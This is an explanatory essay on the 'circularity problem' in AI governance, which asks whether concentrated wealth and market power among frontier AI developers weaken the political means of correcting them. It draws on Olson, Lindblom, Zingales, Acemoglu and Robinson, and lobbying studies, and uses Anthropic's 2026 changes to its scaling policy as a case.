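# The circularity problem in AI governance: whether concentrated power blocks its own correction

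## The argument and the terms it uses

The circularity problem in AI governance is the claim that concentrated power over artificial intelligence weakens the political conditions needed to correct it. Power concentration here means a growing share of economic, political or military capacity in the hands of a few firms, people or state bodies. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Many economists and activists, and some heads of these companies, think the technology is heading in a bad direction. Most of them propose that governments redirect AI incentives by changing laws, taxes, funding or ownership so that developers profit from building different AI, or from building it more safely. The circularity problem casts doubt on this remedy because governments depend on voters, donors and investors,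 and companies that grow rich on the present course gain some influence over all three.

Political scientists raised the same doubt about large corporations in the 1970s, and the word "circularity" comes from that debate. The sums involved have since grown. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026.

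### The argument in five steps

1. What AI developers build follows their incentives, chiefly what earns money and attracts investment.
2. Firms in competition cannot change those incentives alone, because a firm that holds back loses ground to rivals that do not.
3. Only collective political action can change the incentives for every firm at once.
4. The present course concentrates its gains, and the winners can spend part of them on influence over that political action.
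5. So correction gets harder as the need for it grows.

The conclusion needs an assumption that is missing from the list. Correction gets harder only if the winners' influence grows faster than countervailing power, meaning the organised groups (unions, rival industries, courts, voters) that can check a dominant actor. If AI puts a million people out of work, for example, the firms have more money to spend on politics, but there are also a million more angry voters. Only evidence can show which effect is larger.

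### Incentives and competition

The argument starts from a claim by Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that regulation shapes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two economists at MIT, make the fuller case in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). A technology like AI can replace workers, or it can give them new tasks and make their work more valuable. Which of these happens depends on who makes the choice, not on the technology itself. As Joshua Gans summarises the point in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, actors other than labour will choose automation if the choice is theirs. Acemoglu calls some of the results "so-so technologies". His example is the supermarket self-checkout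 machine, which adds little to output but moves work to customers and wealth to shareholders.

The evidence for this is mostly historical. *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023) gives some of the book's examples. British peasants had no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300, while cathedrals were being built, and workers in the Industrial Revolution struggled for about a century to get any share of the gains from textiles and railways. In the three decades after the Second World War, the gains spread widely in the United States. Johnson attributes the better periods to automation combined with new tasks for people and "sufficient countervailing power in society".

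Acemoglu and Johnson describe something close to the circularity problem. They write that AI's current path is "neither good for the economy nor for democracy", and that the two problems "reinforce each other". People who gain economically from AI can gain political influence at the expense of wider democratic participation. Surveillance and engagement-driven social media also damage democracy directly.

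Acemoglu and Johnson wrote in the book that AI could not perform essential tasks involving social interaction, adaptation, flexibility and communication, but few people who use current models would agree. Their argument about the direction of technology still holds, and may even be stronger, because the better AI gets at replacing people, the more a firm can earn by using it to do so. Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that redirecting AI towards uses that complement people has "been my bugbear for almost two decades". However, a pattern across nine centuries shows only that those in charge tend to steer technology towards their own profit, not that an AI company which steered differently would fail.

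The best-documented case is Anthropic's. In September 2023 the company, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to have certain safeguards in place if its models developed dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a paper by the research institute GovAI, recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

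The company's explanation is close to the second step of the argument. In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames "a collective action problem", where many would gain from acting together but each gains by leaving the effort to others. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported the remark and added that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

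Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons for the change in the post that announced it. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Current models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time the trials finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals on which it grades itself, and risk reports every three to six months. It also keeps some promises that apply only when it can be confident that rival developers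 are doing the same.

This evidence is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since a company that wants to keep going has reason to claim that stopping would be futile. It also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". And it has taken less demanding measures without waiting for anyone else. In May 2025 it activated a stricter tier of safeguards, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the 2023 policy. Competition seems to leave room for restraint when the burden on the company is small.

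Some critics reject the explanation altogether. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), called the coalition rare. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists AI safety researchers and AI ethicists alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc. By November 24, more than 1,000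 people had signed.

The organisers cite the dropped pause commitments as one of their main charges. Anthropic's own documents show that it weakened the pledge, but the claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to reconcile with a public post explaining the change on the day it took effect. The main disagreement is about motive. Anthropic describes a constraint, while the signatories describe an ambition to amass power. Signatures, however many, are poor evidence of someone else's motives. The two explanations support different steps of the argument. If Anthropic is right, competition is the obstacle, whereas if the signatories are right, a leading firm is already bending the rules that would restrain it.

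Both readings lead to a demand for political action. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for mandatory government testing of advanced models. Axios immediately predicted, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that he would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in his company's dominance. In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower capability gains and warning of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agreed about the race, but objected that the company winning it should not set its speed.

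Karpf and others fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company then promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode gives the fear some support, because a leading developer was drafting law for its own industry, but it also shows a limit, because people with far less money got the company to reconsider. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

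The "only" in "only collective political action" is probably too strong. Anthropic's policy mentions auditors and standards bodies as a stopgap. Promises that take effect once rivals make the same promise can also get around a collective action problem, but they depend on firms being able to check on each other and on none gaining too much from a breach. Law is the obvious candidate for securing expensive restraint over several years.

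### Why a few firms out-organise the public

The fourth step, from concentrated gains to political influence, relies on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people with a shared interest do not necessarily organise to pursue it. A favourable law benefits everyone in the group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member weighs the money and effort of contributing against only their own share of the benefit.

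Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose a lax rule on AI is worth $1 billion to each of five firms and costs each of 200 million adults $50. The firms gain $5 billion and the public loses $10 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. Suppose also that winning a campaign over the rule costs $100 million, and that each dollar spent raises the chance of winning by the same amount. A firm then gains an expected $10 for each dollar it spends, while a citizen who spends a dollar opposing the rule gains an expected one two-millionth of a dollar. If every adult gave a dollar, the public would have $200 million, twice what it needs to win, and each person would come out $49 ahead. But each person would do better by keeping the dollar and letting the others pay.

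Under Olson's condition, a member of a group will pay for a collective gain alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the total gain to the group, *F* is the member's share of it and *C* is the cost of getting it. In the example, each of the five firms would gain one fifth of $5 billion, or $1 billion. The campaign costs $100 million, so any one of the firms would fund it without help. For a citizen, *F* × *V* is $50, far less than the cost.

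Citizens do have 200 million votes, which the firms lack. Political economists call this de jure power, meaning power that formal rules confer. The firms have the advantage in de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force, whatever the formal rules say. Voting takes little effort, so the free-rider problem is less severe there than in fundraising or lobbying. But working out how to vote on a technical question does take effort, and Olson's logic applies to that effort too.

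Five firms can easily organise to lobby and still be unable to organise the pause in Anthropic's story, because the two differ in what a firm gains by acting alone. A firm that lobbies for a lax rule benefits even if its rivals contribute nothing. A firm that pauses while its rivals continue bears the whole loss and may get nothing, because somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway. Small numbers still help with a pause, since five firms can watch each other more easily than five hundred can. That is one reason to take the favourable replies from Altman and Musk seriously, and perhaps to expect more cooperation among the developers than the argument alone implies.

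In Olson's theory, large groups can organise when they offer members something outsiders do not get, or when they can compel membership, as many trade unions have done. The theory does not predict who wins when small groups with large stakes are on both sides, and AI has many such groups. The head of the Authors Guild and a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing AI models openly, both signed the November statement. Groups also have to turn campaign money into law, and assessing how reliably they do so requires formal models and lobbying data.

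### Lindblom's circle

Olson's firms have to spend money to get their way, but Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that firms often don't need to. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. Governments can forbid firms to do things but can hardly order them to expand; governments must therefore offer inducements. Because officials tend to lose office when unemployment is high, they treat the needs of business as a public concern and anticipate its objections, without being bribed and perhaps without being lobbied. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. A common name for it now is the structural power of business, meaning the influence firms have without lobbying because governments depend on their investment. Anthropic's own account of February 2026 describes something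 similar when it attributes slow government action to a shift towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Lindblom used "circularity" to name a further problem. In the textbook picture, citizens elect officials to act on their preferences, and those officials regulate business. But business helps to form those preferences through advertising, its influence in the media, and officials who constantly repeat its point of view because they need its cooperation. To that extent, citizens ask for what business is already willing to give, and popular control is circular. Lindblom thought the effect was strongest on what he called the grand issues, such as private enterprise itself, the autonomy of the corporation and the distribution of wealth, where open debate tends to fade. On secondary issues, he expected lively conflict in which business could lose.

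The circularity problem in AI governance is broader than Lindblom's circle because it includes campaign money and structural power as well as the shaping of opinion, which is still important. Johnson complains that "a lot of people feel technology just descends on you", and he and Acemoglu want a public debate that reaches beyond industry leaders and drops the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Voters who think AI cannot be steered will not ask anyone to steer it. The signatories of the November statement make a related charge, that Anthropic uses its safety branding to court the public.

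David Vogel, the best known of Lindblom's critics, pointed out in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s Congress passed one environmental, consumer and workplace safety law after another over the objections of large companies. Business recovered its influence only later. If the privileged position of business is a permanent feature of market economies, it cannot explain why business loses badly in one decade and wins in the next. Critics also doubted that business acts as a single group, since companies in different industries often want opposite things from government.

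Lindblom's defenders can fairly reply that clean air rules were a secondary issue and left corporate autonomy intact. But if they classify every defeat for business as secondary after the fact, no defeat can count as evidence against the theory, so the issues need to be classified beforehand. For AI, a duty to publish safety plans looks secondary, while a power to decide which systems companies may build, or how fast, looks grand because it affects the firm's autonomy. If Lindblom was right, disclosure laws should pass fairly often, and laws granting that kind of power should fail or never reach a vote.

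### Who would carry out the cure

If Olson and Lindblom are right that officials bend to concentrated business, reformers cannot count on those officials to restrain it. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, call overlooking this kind of problem the inside/outside fallacy in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013). A writer commits the fallacy by taking an outsider's view to explain a problem by officials' self-interest, then proposing a remedy that needs the same officials to be public-spirited. Their model case is a scholar who argues that all officials grab for power and that judges should therefore adopt some doctrine to restrain them, forgetting that judges are officials too. A writer who blames weak AI laws on legislators' desire for donations, and then calls on those legislators to pass strong ones, makes the same mistake.

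Economists had already named this difficulty the "determinacy paradox". If a theory predicts what a government will do, it also predicts what the government will do with the theorist's advice. A complete proposal therefore has to cover both demand, by describing a good policy, and supply, by identifying somebody with "both the capacity and motivation" to change the rules. Posner and Vermeule see four ways out of the paradox and criticize all of them.

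The simplest way to remove the contradiction is to assume aligned motives, meaning that the officials in question care about the public good as the adviser does, or at least care more than other officials. That assumption may be false. Research on judges suggests that they are most ideological in high-stakes cases, which are the ones that matter here. A weaker version assumes that officials act selfishly 95 percent of the time and generously the other 5. Posner and Vermeule reply that an occasional generous act may not do good in a system where everyone else is still selfish, so its effects have to be worked out.

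People might also leave the system for a time. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has argued that in rare "constitutional moments" a mobilized public rewrites basic rules in ways that ordinary politics would never allow. The hope that a frightening AI accident will make legislators disregard their donors relies on the same idea. Posner and Vermeule regard this kind of explanation as a deus ex machina unless someone explains how people set aside their usual incentives, and why they would not use the moment to write rules that suit themselves even better.

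Ad hoc stipulation is the least promising of the four. An actor breaks the pattern once and declares that the act sets no precedent, as the US Supreme Court did in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. Later actors have their own motives and no reason to respect the declaration. A government that took emergency control of AI companies "just this once" would be asking others to trust a similar declaration.

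The remaining answer is to give advice that serves the listener's own interests, and Posner and Vermeule find this the most coherent. Their example is the filibuster, the US Senate rule that lets a minority block legislation. Each party keeps it for the day it loses its majority, but a reformer might persuade both that they would gain over time from being able to legislate. Such advice rarely works, because private and public interest have to coincide and the actor must not have noticed that they do.

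AI might offer a larger opening of this kind than most subjects. If Anthropic has described the race correctly, frontier developers who would each like to slow down have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them all. The industry would then use its political influence to support at least one correction, which would reverse the fourth step of the argument. If the signatories of the November statement have described the company correctly, Anthropic will support only rules that protect its lead. The test is how the firms respond to a proposed binding rule that burdens the leader as much as everyone else. Even a rule the firms welcomed might cover only the dangers they fear themselves. A developer worried about losing control of its models has no comparable reason to want less automation of other people's jobs.

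Charles Barzun, a law professor at the University of Virginia, disputed in *Getting Substantive* (2013) that the fallacy is common. He argued that one can consistently distrust legislators and trust judges, because federal judges have secure tenure, protected salaries and their own professional norms. In his view, Posner and Vermeule find a contradiction only because they assume that judges maximise their power like everyone else, which is a substantive claim they say they are not making. Barzun seems right, and his point applies to AI as well. A senator who needs campaign money, a judge with life tenure and a voter in a local referendum are under very different pressures, so anyone who claims that AI wealth buys influence over "politics" has to say whose decisions it buys.

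### Three strengths of the claim

The term "circularity problem" can refer to at least three claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The mildest version holds that concentration makes correction harder, so that laws come later and are weaker than if the same technology's profits had been spread among more people. Because this is a claim about degree, the passage or defeat of a single law is little evidence either way. Broader patterns would count against it. For example, legislatures might regulate rich, united industries as readily as poor, divided ones, or heavy political spending by AI companies might leave votes unchanged or provoke a backlash large enough to cancel its effect. A finding that regulation speeds up as an industry grows richer would be especially strong evidence against the claim, unless public alarm had grown for some unrelated reason.

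A much stronger version of the argument holds that correction is impossible without an outside shock, such as a war, a depression or a split in the elite that has nothing to do with the technology. One clear case of a dominant and reasonably united industry losing a major fight to organised opponents in ordinary times would refute it. Almost any year contains something that a defender of this version could call a shock, so it helps to define the term in advance. A shock is outside if its causes lie outside the contest between the industry and its opponents. A disaster caused by AI itself therefore does not qualify. If such a disaster led to effective regulation, the harm would have produced its own correction, which this version denies can happen.

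According to the last version, ordinary politics can still correct the course of AI but after some point no longer can, for instance because AI does most of the work and governments and firms no longer need the cooperation of the people they would be ignoring. Successful corrections today are not evidence against this claim, because it allows for them. History cannot refute it directly either, because no past elite could do without workers and soldiers. The evidence therefore has to concern the mechanism. It would count against the claim if past corrections turned out to owe little to strikes, tax revolts and other ways of withholding cooperation, or if means of correction that do not depend on labour, such as courts, elections and public ownership, proved able to remain effective on their own. Anyone who defends this version also needs to describe the threshold so that an observer could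 recognise when it is reached, because otherwise the date can always be moved and the claim can never be shown to be false.

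## How money and market power turn into political influence

### The Medici vicious circle

In the fourth step of the argument, the winners turn part of their gains into influence. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. Money buys political power, which is then used to make more money. He argues that market power, the ability to charge more than competition would allow, increases both a firm's ability to gain political power and its need for it.

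Firms gain political influence partly through promises. Cash bribes are illegal and fairly rare in rich countries, so firms offer officials other things, such as the prospect of a good job later. That prospect is worth something only if the firm survives. Zingales writes that at the height of the financial crisis, Citigroup's offers were not very credible because people doubted the bank would survive, while JPMorgan Chase looked safe. A secure firm can therefore gain influence without spending anything.

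Firms with market power need political influence because they fear what a government could take from them. A firm in a competitive market has little to lose, but a firm with large, secure profits has a lot. It is most exposed if it got its position through luck or by arriving first, because the government could then give that position to someone else with little harm to the economy. By this reasoning, a frontier AI developer has less to fear as long as its lead depends on skill.

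Zingales gives the example of the East India Company, which received a 15-year monopoly on its trade in 1600. Whenever the monopoly was due to expire, the company lobbied and paid bribes to extend it, and at one point it lent the British Treasury £3.2 million. It kept the last part of the monopoly, the tea trade, until 1833.

The circle does not always close. The video rental chain Blockbuster built a network of shops that rivals could hardly match, and then lost its business to the internet. Zingales has no objection to temporary dominance of this kind, since the hope of it leads firms to innovate. He lists five factors outside the market that decide whether money and power go on feeding each other:

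- the main source of political power, which may be armed force or elections
- the state of the media market, including whether a few owners or advertisers control it
- the independence of prosecutors and judges
- the rules on campaign finance
- the dominant ideology, including how much the public minds being governed in the interests of business

The United States loosened the hold of business on politics between the Progressive Era and the New Deal, which suggests that concentrated power does not always block its own correction.

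According to Zingales, firms are better placed to gain political influence if they dominate the job market for a particular skill or can present their own interest as a noble cause. Both descriptions seem to fit the leading AI developers. An official who understands frontier models has few private employers to choose from besides these developers, and the developers say they are building the technology for everyone's benefit.

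### How an elite can buy back what a reform takes away

Giving ordinary citizens more formal power may not break the circle. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which doing so can change nothing. A 2006 working paper of the same title gives the full derivation. One of their cases is the American South, where slavery ended in 1865 and the freed slaves gained the vote, but the region kept its plantations and its badly paid workers, and income per head stayed at about half the national average until the 1940s.

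In the model, a few landowners face a large population of workers. In each period, the stronger side decides whether landowners may hold wages down and whether the country will be a democracy in the next. The landowners buy de facto power, for example through lobbying, bribery or paramilitaries. The workers are too numerous to organise reliably, so their de facto power varies by chance. Democracy gives them a fixed amount of de jure power as well.

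If *M* landowners each spend *θ*, and each unit of money buys *φ* units of power, the elite's total power is *φMθ*. Democracy gives workers a fixed gain *η*, so the elite's net advantage, *x*, is *φMθ* in a dictatorship and *φMθ* − *η* in a democracy. A larger *x* gives the elite a better chance of winning, and *f*(*x*) is the extra chance that one more unit of *x* brings.

Each landowner goes on spending until one more unit of money brings back exactly one unit of expected benefit. If a victory is worth *B* to each landowner, spending stops where:

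Dictatorship: *φ* × *f*(*φMθ*ₙ) × *B* = 1

Democracy: *φ* × *f*(*φMθ*ᵈ − *η*) × *B* = 1

Here *θ*ₙ is spending per landowner in a dictatorship (a "nondemocracy" in the original) and *θ*ᵈ is spending per landowner in a democracy. *B* is the same in both lines. It consists of the extra income from low wages plus the value of starting the next period in a dictatorship, and a victory brings both of these whatever regime the country has now. Since *φ* is also the same, *f* must have the same value in both lines. Each extra unit of power adds less than the one before it at these stopping points, so *f* can only match if the net advantage matches too:

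*φMθ*ᵈ − *η* = *φMθ*ₙ, and therefore *Mθ*ᵈ = *Mθ*ₙ + *η*/*φ*

The landowners together spend *η*/*φ* more in a democracy. This is exactly enough to cancel the workers' gain, so the landowners' chance of winning does not change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

In an invented example, there are ten landowners, one unit of money buys one unit of power, and a victory is worth 250 to each landowner. In the relevant range, the elite's chance of winning is 1 − 10/*x*. A reform then gives the workers 20 units of power.

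| Situation | Elite spending | Workers' fixed gain | Net advantage | Elite's chance of winning | Return on one more unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 50 | 0 | 50 | 80% | 1.00 |
| After it, with spending unchanged | 50 | 20 | 30 | 67% | 2.78 |
| After the elite adjusts | 70 | 20 | 50 | 80% | 1.00 |

The reform fails because the landowners respond by spending more. If each still spent 5, another unit of money would bring each of them 2.78 units of benefit, so they keep spending until the return on another unit falls back to 1. Each then spends 7, and low wages are as likely as before the reform.

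Olson's free-rider problem also limits how much the elite spends, because each landowner counts only their own gain of 250 and ignores the 2,250 that goes to the other nine. If the ten acted as one person, they would spend about 158 before the reform and win about 94 percent of the time. A smaller elite is therefore more dangerous in the model.

Acemoglu and Robinson stress that the exact result is fragile. It depends mainly on money buying as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Suppose instead that the democracy enforces laws against bribery and political violence, so that each unit of money buys only half as much power. If a victory is still worth 250, the landowners now stop spending once their net advantage reaches about 35. They spend about 111, more than twice as much as before the reform, but their chance of winning falls to about 72 percent.

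Invariance also fails if money buys power at a diminishing rate, or if democracy changes the workers' odds other than by adding a fixed amount. It fails too if the elite cannot immediately reverse a democracy's economic rules, because winning is then less profitable in the short term. Acemoglu and Robinson still expect the elite to win back part of what it lost in these cases. A large enough gain for the workers, however, may make spending pointless and democracy permanent. Smaller gains can even make the elite slightly more likely to win, because it has more to lose from democracy and fights harder to end it.

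In another version of the model, abolishing democracy takes more power than influencing its economic policy. Elections may then continue for a long time while the elite gets the policies it wants even more often than it would under a dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. This version is probably the closest to worries about AI, since few people expect AI companies to abolish elections.

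A law that gives a regulator new powers over AI companies resembles the workers' 20 units. If the companies can buy influence as cheaply as before, they have a reason to spend more until they have weakened the law or its enforcement. But in the model, only the elite can choose to spend more. Unions, rival industries and campaign groups cannot respond in kind, so the model leaves out most countervailing power. Acemoglu and Robinson also say that their historical cases illustrate the theory rather than test it.

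### When an advantage grows without limit

Acemoglu and Robinson explain how an elite can hold its position, but the prize in their model never grows. The circularity problem needs something more, namely that a political victory adds to the resources available for the next one. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on the loop gain, which is how much of an initial advantage returns after one round of feedback. As an illustration only, start with an advantage of 10 units:

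Loop gain 0.4: 10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7

Loop gain 0.9: 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

With a loop gain of 1, each round adds another 10 units and the total never settles. A feedback loop with a gain between 0 and 1 eventually levels off, and the mildest version of the circularity problem requires only a loop of this kind.

Nobody has measured the loop gain for AI. It would be the product of at least three links: how much political effort extra market power produces, how much that effort changes policy, and how much the changed policy adds to market power. Because the links multiply, strong evidence for one is little evidence for the whole loop if another is weak.

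### Do firms with more market power lobby more?

The best evidence is on the first link. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) studied how American companies' political spending changed after they merged. In their theory, which extends Olson's, firms in a competitive industry would compete away part of the profit from lobbying by cutting prices, even if every firm agreed to pay its share of the campaign. After a merger, they keep more of that profit.

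Suppose a monopolist in the paper's simple market earns a profit of 25, and a new rule raises what customers will pay by one unit. The rule adds 5.25 to the monopolist's profit. If two firms competed in that market, it would add about 4.7 to their combined profit, and with ten firms it would add about 1.7. The same political favour is therefore worth about three times as much to a monopolist as to ten competitors together.

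To test the idea, Cowgill and colleagues used data on about 15,000 firms between 1999 and 2017. They treated firms that would eventually merge as a single unit from the start and added up their lobbying spending before and after the merger, because a merged company will spend more than either of its parts did. They also controlled for total revenue.

Because mergers are not random, two research designs were used to estimate their effect on lobbying. The first follows merging firms over time and compares them with firms that did not merge in that period, allowing for trends by industry and type of firm. The second relies on mergers coming in waves across the economy, with some firms more exposed to a wave because of their existing characteristics. In both designs, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year after the average merger, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging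 firms usually spent.

Mergers also brought new firms into politics. Only 8 percent of firms lobbied at the start of the period, and a merger raised the chance that a firm would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Firms with such a team went on to lobby in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. The increases were larger when the merging firms were big or came from the same industry, as the theory predicts. Campaign donations rose by roughly $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but this evidence was weaker because the increase was not statistically significant in every test.

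This is the closest thing to causal evidence for any part of the loop. Cowgill and colleagues tested two other explanations and found little sign that firms lobbied more beforehand to get the merger approved or faced more political risk afterwards. A causal reading still requires that, after controls, the timing of mergers is unrelated to changes in the payoff from lobbying. The paper mostly calls the relationship an "association", which seems right.

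In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) described a feedback loop in which market power and political power reinforce each other. Their data cover only the first half of that loop, since they measured what firms spent and not what they got for it. However, Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani (2023), whom they cite, looked at whole industries and did not find a strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is.

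### Whose preferences become policy

The second link, from political effort to policy, is much harder to establish. The most famous attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of Americans at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and with the positions of interest groups.

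Gilens and Page compared the influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups on US policy. Considered separately, all three seemed to matter. The coefficient, which measures how closely a group's support goes with the adoption of a policy, was 0.64 for average citizens and 0.81 for the affluent. When Gilens and Page put all three groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for the affluent stayed high at 0.76, while the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Newspapers reported that America was an oligarchy, but the study did not use that word for its result.

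Bashir (2015) argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the method could not support that conclusion. Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. When preferences are this similar, it is hard to tell statistically which group the government is following.

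Bashir showed the problem by applying a version of the original method to simulated data in which he had set the influence of average citizens himself. When he set their true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method produced an estimate of essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. These false results disappeared when he reduced the correlation between the two groups.

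He also counted how often each group won, and the figures show little sign of an oligarchy. Middle-income and affluent Americans were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, and the middle-income side won 47 percent of them. The affluent won 32 percent of the time when average citizens and interest groups both opposed them. Average citizens won 30 percent of the time when the affluent and interest groups both opposed them.

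But the 47 percent is weaker evidence of popular influence than it looks. As Bashir notes, middle-income Americans were more likely to favour the status quo in these disputes. Most proposals fail whoever supports them (about two thirds of the 1,779 did not lead to full change within four years), so a group that often favours the status quo will often get its way without influencing policy.

So the data show neither that average citizens are powerless nor that they have much power. Bashir himself accepts that the wealthy and business have advantages. Both sides rely on correlations that leave most of what government does unexplained. The full Gilens and Page model accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. The affluent in these surveys are also a poor stand-in for a company or a billionaire, since a tenth of the population is at or above the 90th percentile.

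### Why is there so little money in politics?

If political spending earned a large return, firms should spend far more on it than they do. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02 percent of its revenue. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder addressed it in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They argued that most campaign contributions are a form of political participation rather than an investment, and that donations have little visible effect on how legislators vote.

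That is a serious objection to the circularity problem, at least for campaign money. Zingales offers two replies. The first is that firms do not need to spend much because the public opposing them is so badly organised. They spend money only in close cases, so a researcher who compares donations with results will find little correlation even if business nearly always wins. This is plausible and fits Olson's theory well.

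Zingales's second reply is that the real threat to officials is exclusion from well-paid jobs after they leave office. He compares it to the power of a Mafia boss, which nobody would measure by the size of the bribes he pays. Officials rarely suffer this exclusion, and Zingales takes its rarity as proof of how well the threat works. That goes too far, because exclusion would also be rare if no such threat existed. And if common exclusion would count as evidence of corporate power, its absence cannot count as evidence too.

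Zingales is more convincing when he recommends looking at what companies obtain instead of what they spend. Congress has extended copyright whenever Disney's rights in Mickey Mouse were close to expiring, although longer terms cannot give dead authors an incentive to write. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly, but the commissioners voted unanimously to drop the case. People from Google and associated companies visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. The visits show that Google had access, but not that access decided the case.

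Zingales also cites two statistical studies. Thomas Lambert (2015) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. This is a correlation, and banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that also affect their dealings with regulators. Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang (2017) found that companies' share prices rose an extra 1 percent in the two months after their executives visited the White House. Investors may have expected favours, or the White House may have invited executives whose companies were already doing well.

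The third link, from favourable policy back to market power, has the least systematic support. The East India Company is a clear historical case, and economists have built models in which politicians protect a dominant firm from competition. But a clear case shows only that the link can exist, not how strong it usually is, and the loop gain depends on that strength.

### Where AI is concentrated

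Zingales believed that American industry was becoming more concentrated, citing evidence that concentration had risen in more than three quarters of US industries over two decades. Later work makes the trend less clear, because the result depends on how one defines a market. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study of narrowly defined product markets in which typical concentration fell between 1994 and 2019. National averages are therefore weak evidence about concentration in AI, which needs to be measured separately.

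Akimitsu measures market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure in competition policy. The index adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage market shares, so a single seller scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. His figures are as of July 2026, though some underlying data are a year or two older.

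| Part of the AI supply chain | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

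Frontier AI developers, the companies at the centre of the political argument, are in the least concentrated part of the supply chain. One firm sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run models, but no developer has a comparable share of the market for models. This complicates a simple version of the Medici circle. If developers compete hard, competition should erode much of what they gain from a favourable law, as Cowgill and colleagues' theory implies, and they should have less reason to lobby for one together.

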